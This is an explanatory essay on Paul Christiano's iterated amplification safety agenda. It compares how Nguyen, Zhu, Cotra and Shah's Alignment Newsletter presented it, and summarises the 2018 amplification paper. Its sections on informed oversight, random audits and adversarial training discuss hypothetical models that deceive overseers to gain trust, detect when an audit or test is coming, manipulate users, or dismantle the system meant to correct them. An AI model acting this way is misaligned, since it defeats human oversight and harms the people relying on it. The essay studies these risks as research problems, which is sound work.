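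It matters that the copies are fresh, because if the same three voted throughout and a changed copy stayed changed, the chance of a bad majority by the end would be 69%, which is worse than having no vote. Nguyen adds new copies each year and notes that their decisions mustn't be perfectly correlated, but she doesn't say how the new copies would avoid inheriting an earlier change.

Voting is also harder when a task can have many good answers, like writing a letter, than when it has one right answer, like a calculation. Christiano imagined 99 good answers and one bad one, with agents that pick at random and can't recognise each other's good answers. However many agents take part, they can't get the error rate below 1%. In his procedure, three agents therefore discuss the task, each proposes an action, and all three vote for every proposal they approve of. This leaves them less time for the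 task, so some of the ability gained from amplification is lost. The procedure also fails if the bad agent is much cleverer than the other two and can persuade them.

### When one input misleads every copy

Nguyen continues the story by giving Kim a crush. Kim almost never steals, but always does if the crush says to. The copies have the same crush, so they all approve the theft.

Security amplification tries to make such inputs harder to find. Zhu describes it as reducing the set of questions that make a group of agents "go insane". In his October 2016 essay, Christiano preferred to measure how hard it is to find a bad input, because someone looking for one doesn't pick inputs at random. A system with a million weaknesses that nobody can find is safer than one with a single obvious weakness.

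The method is to limit what each copy of the AI sees. In Nguyen's example, somebody asks an AI with internet access why the Roman Empire was so successful. The copy at the top sees the question but never the internet. Copies at the bottom look up small facts, and those in between combine a few short answers at a time. A manipulative essay online would reach the system only in fragments.

Nguyen suggests cutting the material into strings of ten words, which works if harmful inputs are long and complicated, as Nguyen explicitly assumes. But the first example in Christiano's essay is a magic phrase, "not playing solitaire", that makes an agent fail whenever it sees or even thinks of the words. A ten-word string could deliver the whole phrase to one copy. In Christiano's own procedure, which he called meta-execution, no copy has to read the whole sentence. One copy sees only the word "solitaire"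 and answers questions about it, and other copies work out the sentence's meaning by asking such questions. He also wanted the copies to choose their words partly at random, to make it harder for an attacker to steer one of them into producing the phrase.

Christiano admitted this might not work. A persuasive but mistaken argument is harder to make harmless than a phrase, because somebody eventually has to judge whether a conclusion follows. He later added a note to the essay saying the basic approach was still plausible but meta-execution couldn't work on its own. Even a successful version would remove only weaknesses inherited from the original human. Training can introduce new ones, which the overseer has to catch during distillation.

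### What the overseer has to know

Christiano introduced informed oversight with an example about plagiarism. An AI has to write an original piece of criticism using a large library. The overseer is the better critic, but has time to look at only a few of the books. If the AI copies from a book the overseer hasn't read, the overseer may give the work nine out of ten when it deserves one out of ten.

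Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the difficulty more precisely. The overseer's score has to be an efficient estimate of the action's true value *relative to the agent*, which roughly means that the agent can't know in advance where the score will be wrong. The plagiarist knows exactly where it will be wrong, so a smarter overseer is not enough. The overseer also needs to know whatever the model knows about its own action.

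Nguyen explains that the overseer has to know why the model chose an action as well as what it did, because a model could behave well to gain trust and exploit it later. She then describes "ascription universality", Christiano's name for the property that would make a system a good enough overseer. Such a system is right whenever it disagrees with a sufficiently simpler one. An overseer with this property would understand the model at least as well as the model understood itself. Nguyen rightly calls the idea vague, since nobody had said how much simpler the other system must be.

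In a forum discussion, someone asked whether the overseer would have to reverse-engineer the model completely. The reply, apparently from Christiano, was that the overseer has to learn what facts the model knows, which is less than understanding everything the model does. But training can give a model knowledge that the overseer's step-by-step reasoning never reaches. He called it "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that the overseer has all of that knowledge.

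Security amplification makes oversight harder. As Nguyen points out, the model could produce an output that corrupts its overseer, so each copy in the overseeing team should see only a small piece of it. But the copies may then fail to recognise a plan spread across all the pieces.

### The tax auditor

Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so Zhu proposes making them rarely and at random, with very severe punishments. He compares the overseer to a boss questioning an employee about a report and to an auditor examining a company's expenses. He writes that even someone 99% sure of getting away with tax evasion wouldn't try it if the government tortured and murdered the families of people it caught.

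Zhu links to a more precise version, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which starts from a check that has some chance, however small, of detecting a forbidden action. The penalty is inversely proportional to that chance, so halving the chance doubles the penalty. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who made the same argument about criminal punishment in 1789.

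Suppose a deceptive action earns a model 10 points more than an honest one if nobody notices. The overseer audits 1% of actions and takes away 2,000 points when it finds deception.

| How often an audit recognises deception | Chance of being caught | Average gain from deception |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1% | −10.1 points |
| Half the time | 0.5% | −0.05 points |
| One time in ten | 0.1% | +8.0 points |
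| Never | 0% | +10 points |

A larger penalty can make up for rare audits, and to some extent for poor ones. If an audit recognises deception one time in ten, a penalty above 9,990 points is enough, but no penalty is enough if audits never recognise it. The comparison with a tax auditor therefore shows how an overseer who can recognise deception could save money by auditing less often, but it gives no reason to think that the overseer can recognise it.

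Zhu says that the overseer must be able to evaluate the model's explanations extremely thoroughly. When his questioner worries about explanations that only look innocent, he answers that "by assumption" the overseer would catch them. He also says that nothing guarantees that the model's explanations match its real reasoning, but he expects honesty to be easier than lying because a false account will be inconsistent.

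One commenter under the FAQ doubted this, asking how people who can't understand what the model is doing without an explanation could tell whether the explanation is correct. A tax auditor can compare a company's books with bank statements that the company didn't write. The overseer would need a comparable record of the model's reasoning, and producing one is a large part of the informed oversight problem. Zhu calls generating such descriptions a major open problem and says Christiano was working on it more than on any other part of the agenda.

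The comparison also assumes that the threat of punishment can deter the model. Zhu describes the model as too "scared" of an audit to attempt deception. A taxpayer can fear a punishment after reading about it in a newspaper, but a model in reinforcement learning usually learns from rewards and penalties it has received. If deception and audits are both rare, it may never have received the penalty for deception. Saunders explicitly assumes that the agent correctly understands how the penalties work.

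The model must also be unable to tell when an audit is coming. A commenter asked how the scheme would prevent an agent from using 99% of its thinking to behave well while secretly using the other 1% to work out whether it was in a test. The overseer must then be able to punish the model. A government can still punish a tax evader after an audit, but a capable AI might use its deception to remove the overseer. Christiano described the harder problem as a model whose only failure is deciding that it is time to dismantle the system meant to correct it.

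Saunders noticed a side effect that Zhu leaves out. An AI that isn't sure whether its essay accidentally repeats something in the library may avoid Shakespeare, because so many books discuss him, and write about an obscure blog post instead, even if the Shakespeare essay would be more useful. The penalties would also train it to prefer actions that are hard to detect if they turn out to be forbidden. Saunders suggested basing each penalty on a low estimate of the chance of detecting that particular action, but expected this to solve only part of the problem.

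Zhu's image of a boss questioning an employee also differs from Christiano's emphasis. When a commenter objected that explanations alone couldn't reveal bad motives, a reply, apparently from Christiano, described an overseer who examines the model's actions and tests how it would behave in hypothetical situations. The overseer might also share some of the model's internal computation. Because the overseer wouldn't have to take the model's word for anything, Zhu's version makes the scheme sound more dependent on honest answers than it was.

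### Looking for failures in advance

A model may behave perfectly in every situation the overseer has seen and still fail in a new one. In adversarial training, another system searches for inputs that would make the model fail badly, the overseer judges the results, and the developers train the model on the failures. Nguyen suggests having the amplified team do the searching, since it is more capable than the model.

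The obvious weakness is that the search may miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the tenth would take 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. A widely used model will encounter far more situations than any test can cover, so it may reach the thirtieth failure before the testers do.

Christiano later suggested making the search easier by letting the adversary describe a kind of situation without producing an example of it. An adversary might not be able to forge convincing evidence that all the operators have left the building, but it could ask what the model would do if it saw such evidence. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research Christiano mentored at OpenAI, develops this idea. It looks for a standard of "acceptable" behaviour such that people can be happy with any model that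 always meets it and does well on average. The method still needs an overseer that can correctly predict the model's behaviour from a description alone.

Adversarial training was only one of three approaches in Christiano's 2018 essay. Verification would mean proving mathematically that no input leads to disaster, though somebody would first have to define disaster precisely enough for a proof. Transparency would mean looking inside the model. Christiano illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans always do the work, but an alien who could read their minds might find that they do it only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would escape if they could.

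He warned against using transparency carelessly. If developers keep training away the bad thoughts they can understand, they may be left with those they can't.

Nguyen describes adversarial training but not the other two approaches. She later reports the criticism that the agenda's safety mechanisms can't formally verify corrigibility. That is true of the four mechanisms she lists, but a newcomer wouldn't learn from her account that Christiano had considered verification and explained why it was difficult. He thought all three approaches were hard but none was clearly hopeless. He wrote that if nobody could solve the problem, it would seriously call into question whether aligned machine learning was feasible.

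### The missing guarantee

Christiano hoped to argue for safety by induction. If the first system is safe, and each safe system produces another safe one, then all of them are safe. He wanted guarantees that each system would perform well on average and that it would never pursue a goal that conflicts with leaving people in control.

A commenter on Zhu's FAQ argued that these two guarantees weren't enough to ensure that the next system would meet them too. Suppose an amplified team meets both, and distillation then introduces an obscure flaw into the new model. The team might miss it, because performing well *on average* allows for rare failures, and not misbehaving itself doesn't mean it can recognise misbehaviour in others. The commenter proposed a third guarantee, that each system can detect violations by the systems it oversees. It would also have to detect when one of them lacks this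 same ability, or the problem would return a round later.

The reply, apparently from Christiano, was that the performance guarantee already covers this. The team would spend about half of its training trying to verify that the current model is benign, so a team that was bad at this couldn't perform well on average.

This helps, but an average over many checks can still hide a few failures. If checking is half of a team's work, missing a flaw in one check out of 10,000 lowers its overall score by only 0.005%, and that one flaw could be enough to corrupt every later round. The commenter asked how many checks it would take before the mathematics could establish anything useful about a single one, and worried the number would be astronomical. Christiano's side answered that the number of possible models is enormous but enters the formula only through its logarithm, which is much smaller. This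 answer addresses one calculation but doesn't show that real training would meet the guarantee. The commenter was right that the argument needs a separate claim about detecting flaws in others, and the FAQ doesn't state one.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Zhu gives a simple example of well-meaning agents producing a bad result together. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, pursues that goal by counting every view three times.

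Yudkowsky's objection to HCH is a more serious version of this. Nguyen describes it as the worry that whatever makes a group of ordinary people so capable might also make the group harmful.

Christiano's own post supports this with a better reason. He argues that an agent's good intentions can only affect things the agent understands. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The system as a whole might hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use it to order the food they like. Similarly, thousands of kind people could carry out the steps of a program without knowing that it was designing a weapon.

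Yudkowsky asked how workers who live for a day, and can learn no more than algebra in that time, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they did it by following rules they didn't understand, he argued, they couldn't tell whether anyone was using the result for good or evil. Nguyen's summary leaves out this link between understanding and control, so her version sounds more like a general suspicion of complicated systems. She also leaves out his doubts about imitation, which take up much of the post. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood Christiano's view.

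Christiano answered that systems go wrong because something in them is searching hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that weren't doing this, combine them in a way that added ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He said he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned", and he agreed that aligned agents could carry out a harmful search without meaning to, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can split difficult thinking into pieces they understand, and he hoped to settle it with experiments.

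This is a good answer to the claim that he had simply assumed safe parts make a safe whole, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's main question, which was how to combine the agents. A similar concession appears in a later discussion of research at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Dividing a neural network into simple, harmless pieces for analysis isn't enough, because deception can lie in how the pieces interact, so they also have to be unable to "conspire".

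### How finished the agenda was

Zhu lists the four open problems that Christiano considered most important in 2018:

1. Guaranteeing that the assistants are reliable and secure even in the worst case.
2. Extracting useful information about what a machine learning system is thinking.
3. Defining corrigibility precisely enough to show that an AI has it and will keep it.
4. Amplifying an aligned system without introducing misalignment.

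The commenter's three answers all depend on this list. Starting from safe humans is of little use without the fourth item, the argument from corrigibility needs something like the third, and the worst-case techniques are attempts at the first two.

Zhu wrote that the agenda was "not very close" to completion. Parts of these problems, such as understanding what happens inside neural networks, were already broad open questions in machine learning. Zhu thought people often mistook Christiano's optimism about his agenda for a claim to have solved alignment. Christiano was optimistic that researchers would solve the problems well enough for the agenda to work, but didn't consider it anywhere near complete.

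Nguyen writes that many people consider iterated amplification "the most complete" AI safety agenda. The only example she cites is Zhu's FAQ, which calls the agenda one of the most exciting and promising approaches but explains at length how incomplete it is. The two descriptions can both be true, since an unfinished plan can still be more complete than the others. Still, a reader who saw only her opening could easily get the wrong impression. Her summary a few lines later does say it is uncertain whether the agenda will work at all.

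Some of the mechanisms also dropped out of the discussion. Years after Christiano proposed security amplification and meta-execution, a forum reader searched LessWrong for both terms and found only one passing reference from the previous three years. The reader asked whether people had stopped thinking the problem was important or had run out of ideas.

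## How the Alignment Newsletter covered the essays

Someone who wanted to follow work like Christiano's without reading every post and comment thread could subscribe to Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). It began inside the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group where Shah was a PhD student. Shah recalls in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that somebody at a seminar suggested members take turns finding and sharing new papers. He was already finding papers for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. He tested the format on his colleagues for just under two months, then sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018.

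### A summary, then an opinion

A full entry gives the title and author of a paper or post, then a summary, then a separate passage headed "Rohin's opinion" (or "My opinion" in early issues). The items Shah most wanted researchers to read come first, as highlights. He sorted the rest by subject and gave many of them only a link. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began contributing summaries in the autumn of 2018, and others joined later.

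Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they believe are important, so they tend to describe those ideas favourably. A researcher who didn't do the work can help other readers decide how much it matters.

Keeping the summary separate from the opinion also lets readers discount Shah's opinion and still use his summary. In issue 13, he summarised a post by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, and then wrote, "I disagree with the post but most likely I don't understand it." If Shah had mixed the two, readers might have blamed Demski for Shah's confusion.

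The newsletter separated summaries from Shah's opinions, but his judgment still affected which articles he covered and which of a paper's points he included in a summary. By 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work.

Shah also kept strong criticism out of the public issues and put it in a private version for CHAI. When he had a bad impression of a paper, he expected that talking to its authors would improve his opinion about nine times in ten, and he didn't want to attack a caricature of their view in front of a large part of the field. He admitted that this made him more likely to give a wrong impression by accident. A mild public opinion could mean that he had no serious objections or that he had put them in the private version.

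### The paper behind one entry

One entry covers *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the technical paper behind the OpenAI post about five toy problems. The paper is detailed enough for a close comparison.

The experiments used the simplest form of the loop. An expert, H, answers a question after asking the model, X, a fixed number of subquestions one after another, and X learns to predict H's answer. At first X's replies are random, so it can learn only from questions H can answer without help.

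Consulting H about every training question would take a lot of H's time. Christiano and his colleagues therefore recorded H's decisions on some of the questions and trained a second model, H′, to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the replies. H′ can then work with X to produce training examples in H's place. H′ has to keep learning throughout, because X's replies keep changing and H′ has to predict how H would respond to them.

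The method also allows questions about something too large for a person to read, such as a very long design document. X takes in the whole document, while H looks up small facts as needed. In the experiments, these lookups always returned the correct fact.

The first task can be pictured as 64 lockers, each containing a slip with the number of a locker, with no number used twice. The question is which locker you reach if you start at a particular one and follow a given number of slips. To follow 13 slips, H asks X where six slips lead, then where six more lead from there, and looks inside one locker for the last step. X can learn about six slips because six is two lots of three, and H can follow three slips unaided. So X learns about two or three slips first, then four to seven, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

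H was a short program containing this rule. The other four tasks had their own rules, and the table shows how many times each task required the program.

| Task | Question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Which locker do the slips lead to? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of earlier ones? | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |
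| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point on a graph to another? | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues started with problems of size 8 and gradually raised the size to 64, with each increase coming once X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. For comparison, they trained a model by supervised learning on the correct answers, increasing the problem size in the same gradual way.

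Amplification solved all five tasks and needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It also needed about twice as much computation for each question, because H′ and X had to produce an answer before X could learn from it. But the expert only had to provide thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

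This greatly reduces the time needed from the expert, but X itself had to train for slightly longer than the model it was compared with. The rules were also very simple. Christiano and his colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and thought that predicting a human expert might require a good language model.

On the locker task, the amplified team was always more accurate than X at questions of the same difficulty. Iterated amplification needs the overseer to be ahead of the model it trains in this way. The result isn't very strong evidence that this would hold elsewhere, though, because X was learning to imitate the team and had little opportunity to overtake it.

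The team's accuracy fell slightly as the questions got harder. Suppose X is right about six slips 98% of the time. H needs two correct replies from X to follow 13 slips, so if the errors are independent, H gets the right locker only about 96% of the time. X then learns from H's answers.

The paper also discusses why people might be able to split up realistic tasks, which the experiments couldn't test. Christiano and his colleagues argued that managing copies of X should be easier than managing a team of people. The copies don't have to be efficient. If ten of them together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. They can also work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to do in parallel. And they have no office politics, since each copy learns only to solve the problem it is given. These are reasonable arguments for expecting some gain from teamwork,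 but weaker arguments that the gain would continue round after round once a single copy had become very capable.

### What Shah kept and left out

Shah first summarised the paper in issue 30 of the Alignment Newsletter, in the autumn of 2018. When the paper appeared in Christiano's forum sequence the following January, Shah copied his summary and opinion into issue 40.

Shah's three-paragraph summary explains the method well. It covers tasks that nobody can perform or judge, the person who splits a question and consults the AI, the second model that predicts the splitting, and the limited view of a large document. Shah begins with a huge tree of people who pass subquestions to one another, then explains that one person and the current AI can replace the tree by splitting each question only once. Starting with the tree, which Christiano and his colleagues mention only briefly, makes the method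 easier to follow.

He lost more when he described the evidence.

| Subject | In the paper | In Shah's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up hard tasks | The "key assumption", which the experiments don't test on people | The "key insight" |
| Using a program as the expert | No evidence about whether people could do the same | A way to run faster experiments |
| Cost of training | Modestly more steps, and about twice the computation for each question | Slightly more steps |
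| Demands on the expert | Far fewer examples than supervised learning | A second model reduces the need for human data, with no figures |
| Distillation | Supervised learning here, but probably a learned reward in many important uses | The AI learns from the team's answers |
| How the trained model works | Possibly in a totally different way from the expert | Not covered |

The first difference matters most. Shah wrote that people "are capable of decomposing even very difficult tasks into slightly simpler tasks". Christiano and his colleagues hoped this was true and gave reasons for it, but left a convincing demonstration to future work. A reader of the summary would probably think it was already known and that the researchers had built a method on it. The next sentence begins with some caution, "So, in theory", but this applies to the tree of people, not to the claim that people can split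 the tasks.

The omission about distillation is easier to excuse, because Shah accurately described what happened in the experiments. He left out the remark that in many important applications the developers would probably learn a reward from the amplified team and train the model to maximise it. That remark would have given subscribers a good reason to doubt that distillation just means copying, about a year before Dai's list corrected the same impression.

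Leaving out the last point had a similar effect. Zhu's FAQ had also warned that the finished model may not reason in the small, checkable steps used to train it, because it might learn shortcuts for handling the whole problem at once.

Shah called the paper his "new favorite" explanation of how iterated amplification works, and recommended reading all of it because it made other important points that he hadn't included. He warned that it "does not explain a lot of Paul's thinking". It explained one way to train an AI with "a more intelligent and informed overseer". The one-sentence definitions of the scheme don't mention that the overseer is more intelligent and informed.

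The warning was justified. The paper is mostly about where a training signal can come from. Its main safety argument is that simple substitutes for what people want can go wrong, as when an AI trained to maximise reported satisfaction learns to manipulate its users. It doesn't cover corrigibility or the techniques Christiano hoped would prevent rare disasters. But Shah didn't list these omissions, so a newcomer would know there was more to read without knowing what it was about.

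### The FAQ, the sequence and the overviews

Shah included Zhu's FAQ in the highlights of issue 13 on 2 July 2018, the day after Zhu published it. He recommended it but wrote that he wasn't going to summarise it because it was so long and covered so much. The FAQ is listed again later in the issue, under its own category, with a note that Shah had summarised it in the highlights.

This was probably a harmless slip, but many people saw it. LessWrong's editors featured issue 13 a month later, and it still has a higher score there than any other numbered issue. The newsletter therefore did more to advertise the FAQ than to explain it. This was a sensible choice, since the FAQ was already Zhu's summary of Christiano and didn't need summarizing again.

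Shah treated the forum sequences even more generously. In issue 40 he reminded readers to treat every post in them "as though I had highlighted them". One of these sequences was Christiano's and another, on value learning, was Shah's own. The instruction covered even posts that had yet to appear, so readers couldn't use it to tell which of Christiano's essays Shah found most convincing. Shah worried that nobody was giving a fresh view of his own posts but saw no easy solution.

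Shah's separate opinions sometimes went further than the essays. One entry covers an essay on training an agent that knows things about its own work that its overseer can't see, as in Christiano's plagiarism example. According to the summary, transparency (looking inside the model) or explanations might fix this, but would need much more research. Shah thought this gap in knowledge was a major issue, and the strongest argument he knew that transparency is "a necessary ingredient of a solution to alignment".

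Issue 67 linked to Dai's list, but its title was about environments for studying inner alignment failures. Other titles were sometimes about ideas from the amplification essays. Issue 81's was about universality, the property that Christiano wanted an overseer to have, and issue 86's was about experiments on factored cognition.

In August 2020, Shah gave Nguyen's 39-minute overview two sentences in issue 113 of the Alignment Newsletter. He called it an informal description of the full agenda for readers at all levels, and "significantly more comprehensive than past descriptions". This is accurate, but he didn't explain what the agenda is.

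His opinion was more useful. He had enjoyed the overview, especially Christiano's comments in the text, and found it more helpful to see Nguyen's original idea beside the correction than to read a version with the mistake quietly fixed. Seeing both showed him what the misunderstanding was, and he thought it was probably common. This is a good reason to leave errors in an explainer, at least when readers also look at the corrections. Someone who skimmed the overview for its main claims could easily pick up only the errors.

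### How many people it reached

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019. Just over half of them typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15% clicked on a link in it. Two years later it had 2,443 subscribers, of whom about 39% opened an issue and 4% clicked. In May 2022 it had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

If the percentages are shares of all subscribers, they come to these numbers of people:

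| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking on a link | 89 to 133 | About 98 |

Shah himself used this base to estimate how many people opened an issue. If the 4% was a share of only the people who opened it, about 38 people would have clicked in 2021.

So while the audience nearly tripled, the number of people who clicked through to any original paper or post hardly changed and may have fallen. The clicks were also spread over every link in an issue, so usually far fewer than 98 people would have followed the link to any one essay. Readers clicked less partly because Shah had started to write differently. In 2018 he mostly wanted to help researchers decide what to read, but later he included fewer items and made some summaries detailed enough to replace the original. Readers who clicked less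 may have been using the newsletter as he intended.

The figures leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter, and anyone who used Shah's spreadsheet of every summary he had sent. He described the newsletter as little more than a weekly list of changes to this spreadsheet, and suggested searching the spreadsheet before deciding whether to read a paper.

In 2019 Shah didn't know who most of his subscribers were. He estimated that researchers in AI safety, strategy and policy could account for only 100 to 200 of them. When he looked up 25 random subscribers, he put four in the community concerned with existential risk and two among AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, and six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject. He was surprised that people outside the field found the newsletter valuable, because he wrote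 for specialists and didn't explain their jargon. One of his guesses was that it gave some readers an illusion of understanding, though he didn't find that very plausible.

### Could one person's mistake spread?

Shah believed that nearly everyone in AI safety read the newsletter, and he worried that this could cause an information cascade. Many people might come to believe something because he had written it, then notice that everyone else believed it too and become far too confident, even though the apparently independent agreement came from one source.

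He wasn't very worried, because each issue contained so much that he doubted a single idea could spread widely. He thought the risk was limited to big ideas that he repeated often. His best example was his opposition to the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought about AI risk, but their approach still seemed popular among researchers. Even so, he asked readers whether he was underestimating the problem.

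One reader answered that the risk was very low, because it was always clear which opinions were Shah's and which came from the people he was summarising, and because people in this field were unusually alert to information cascades. The reader added that some ideas in the newsletter *ought* to become widely accepted, or the field wouldn't be making progress. As a further protection, two contributors could give different opinions on the same paper.

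Shah replied that he was concerned about cases where he was wrong. Journalists also mark their opinions, and people still agree with them uncritically. He was mainly thinking of researchers who might be too quick to accept what he wrote about areas outside their own. He agreed that cascades weren't a major risk. He was apparently most reassured that the field was alert to them, but he wasn't confident that this was enough.

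Both of them were mainly discussing opinions. A reader who sees "Rohin's opinion" knows to be careful, but has less reason to question a summary. If Shah's "key insight" misled anyone, the opinion label on the next passage would not have helped. Shah also repeated the idea of iterated amplification often, and gave it its own heading in some issues, so his argument that a single idea would get lost among the rest applies to it less than to most. This doesn't show that a cascade happened. Christiano's own posts were freely available, and nobody in the discussion gave an example of a mistake that had spread from the newsletter.

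Readers seldom wrote back, so mistakes in the newsletter would have been hard to notice. Not counting one colleague, someone commented on its content about once every three or four weeks. On LessWrong, 34 of the first 52 issues have no comments. Shah knew of few mistakes in his first year, but thought this was mainly because he got so little feedback.

A commenter suggested posting the more important summaries separately on the forum, where people could discuss and correct them before the email went out. Shah later posted some planned summaries under the original work. When someone on the forum complained that his opinion on a post had concentrated on a minor part of it, Shah said this was a fair point but noted that the part took up much of the section on solutions.

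### The last issues

In 2019, Shah described the Alignment Newsletter as a commitment he renewed three months at a time. Each issue then took about 15 hours of his time. By 2022 he was working at DeepMind, and issue 172 begins with an apology for a long gap. He said he had been busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to continue but couldn't promise an issue every week.

Only one more issue followed, Issue 173, which is about DeepMind's language models. Robert Miles read the issues aloud on the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which dates its recording of Issue 173 to 21 July 2022. Neither the podcast's episode list nor LessWrong's list of issues includes a later one, so the newsletter appears to have stopped there.

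The newsletter's summaries are still easy to find, and a newcomer may not notice how old they are. Their age matters for the opinions as well as the facts. Shah said in 2021 that his views had seemed to change wildly every couple of months until shortly after the newsletter's first anniversary, when they settled down. He wrote his entry on the 2018 paper before then.

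## What Christiano checked, corrected and endorsed

Shah heard little from readers about mistakes in his newsletter, but Christiano himself checked some of the explainers about his agenda. How much his involvement shows about a text's accuracy depends on what he did, though a newcomer who sees his name attached may take it as proof that the text is right. He might publish somebody's explanation on his own site, ask for changes to a draft, write comments for the author to print, or accept the finished text as a fair account of his views. These take very different amounts of reading and agreement, and he could do any one without the others.

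| Explainer | What Christiano did |
|---|---|
| Cotra's summary | Published it on his blog and later included it in his forum sequence |
| Zhu's FAQ | Asked Zhu to correct errors in the drafts and, according to Zhu, endorsed the published text |
| Nguyen's overview | Commented on the first third to half, without endorsing any of it |

### Cotra's post on his blog

The AI Alignment Forum credits Christiano as the curator of the sequence, so he twice chose to present Cotra's summary to his own readers. They could reasonably conclude that he thought it a good introduction, though he might not have written every sentence the same way. Her worked example, for instance, distils by imitation, while he usually had reinforcement learning in mind.

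Nguyen noted another possible difference in a footnote to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, where she quoted Cotra's remark that amplification isn't necessarily a fixed algorithm but "an interactive process directed by human decisions". She thought people might direct it early on, while the AI was still learning to break tasks down, but that later the AI would have to carry out the steps by itself or competitors would overtake it.

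Christiano's comments elsewhere in the overview are closer to Nguyen's position than to Cotra's. He describes both steps as programs that call the model, and writes that the whole point is to design a process that "doesn't require ongoing work". The two descriptions are compatible, since a program could also call on a person at each step. But a reader who took Cotra's sentence as Christiano's settled view would probably expect people to do more in the later rounds than Christiano expected.

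### How the FAQ got its endorsement

Zhu consulted Christiano many times before publishing *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, but earlier drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct. Zhu doesn't list these errors, so readers can't tell which parts of the agenda were hard to get right even for someone who could ask Christiano directly.

Zhu published the FAQ on 1 July 2018. Yudkowsky commented that it would help to know how far Christiano endorsed it. He didn't want to "invest huge amounts arguing with this" until he knew that Christiano either agreed with the FAQ or found Yudkowsky's guess about where the two of them disagreed plausible.

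The FAQ's second paragraph now includes a note that answers Yudkowsky's question. In it, Zhu writes that Christiano has no major disagreements with anything in the FAQ, would have expressed many small points differently, and endorses it as "a reasonable representation of his views". The note begins with "ETA", forum shorthand for "edited to add", and somebody replied to Yudkowsky that the second paragraph "now" contained it. It is therefore fairly clear that Zhu published the FAQ without the note, then added it after Yudkowsky asked his question and before the reply. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, recommended the FAQ to subscribers on 2 July but didn't mention any endorsement, so readers who found it through the newsletter would learn of Christiano's approval only from the FAQ itself.

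Yudkowsky had a good reason to ask, because a long rebuttal would have been wasted work if Christiano had then replied that Zhu had got him wrong. For this purpose, an endorsement only has to show that Christiano will defend what is in the text, not that the agenda would work.

Yudkowsky set out his guess about his disagreement with Christiano. In the argument that followed, a commenter who was apparently Christiano attributed part of the criticism to "a misreading of my proposal". One reader following the exchange thought the progress came mostly from Christiano vetoing Yudkowsky's interpretations. The reader pointed out that this is a slow way to reach agreement, because there are many more wrong interpretations than right ones and ruling one out still leaves the rest. The reader suggested that the two of them sit down together for a weekend. Another reader preferred to have the argument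 in public, where others could learn from it.

The note is also less specific than it looks. Zhu says the FAQ gives his "own views of Paul's views" unless he states otherwise, but some of the opinions seem to be only his. For example, he considers whether an assistant that thinks only in ways its operator approves of might accidentally persuade the operator to become a suicide bomber. He calls this a potentially severe problem but not a dealbreaker, partly because Christiano isn't trying to prevent this kind of bad outcome. He also gives a bolder reason, which he doesn't attribute to Christiano, that some people may be rational enough to reach only correct conclusions if they think for a long time and nobody is trying to mislead them.

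Zhu's argument that corrigibility reinforces itself is similar. He reports Christiano's intuition that it does, then supports it with his own idea of "epistemically corrigible" people, who know that they reason badly in some ways, look for their blind spots, and so come to hold truer beliefs over time. A corrigible assistant would be like this, except that it would be trying to help its operator rather than find the truth. According to the note, Christiano had no major disagreement with this, but that doesn't mean it was why he believed corrigibility was robust. The passages where Zhu names Christiano are the safest guide to what Christiano thought.

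### Eighteen comments on Nguyen's overview

Christiano read part of Nguyen's draft in the summer of 2020, about a year after she wrote it. She printed his comments word for word and left her sentences unchanged, even in two places where he suggested a cut. He made 18 comments, counting his reply to two numbered points in one passage as one.

| Kind of comment | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
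| Scope of the goal | What the agenda is for, and what would count as success | 5 |
| Technical error | How the method works | 5 |
| Wording | Order, emphasis and terms that might confuse readers | 4 |
| Overstatement | Claims that are too strong or too general | 3 |
| A view he no longer holds | Something he may once have said himself | 1 |

Some of these comments could be classified differently. Christiano's objection to the word "self-play" counts here as a comment on scope, because he then explained which kinds of AI he wanted to compete with, but it could equally be a technical correction. Even with one or two comments reclassified, Nguyen was about as likely to be wrong about Christiano's goal as about his method. This is a little surprising, because the goal might seem the easier part to someone with no technical background.

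Not all of Christiano's 18 comments correct errors. In two of them, he starts by calling Nguyen's statement accurate or true, and only adds that it might confuse people or isn't special. In one of the comments on overstatement, he objects to the credit she gives him, because he thought others had already explained why repeated amplification and distillation could be powerful.

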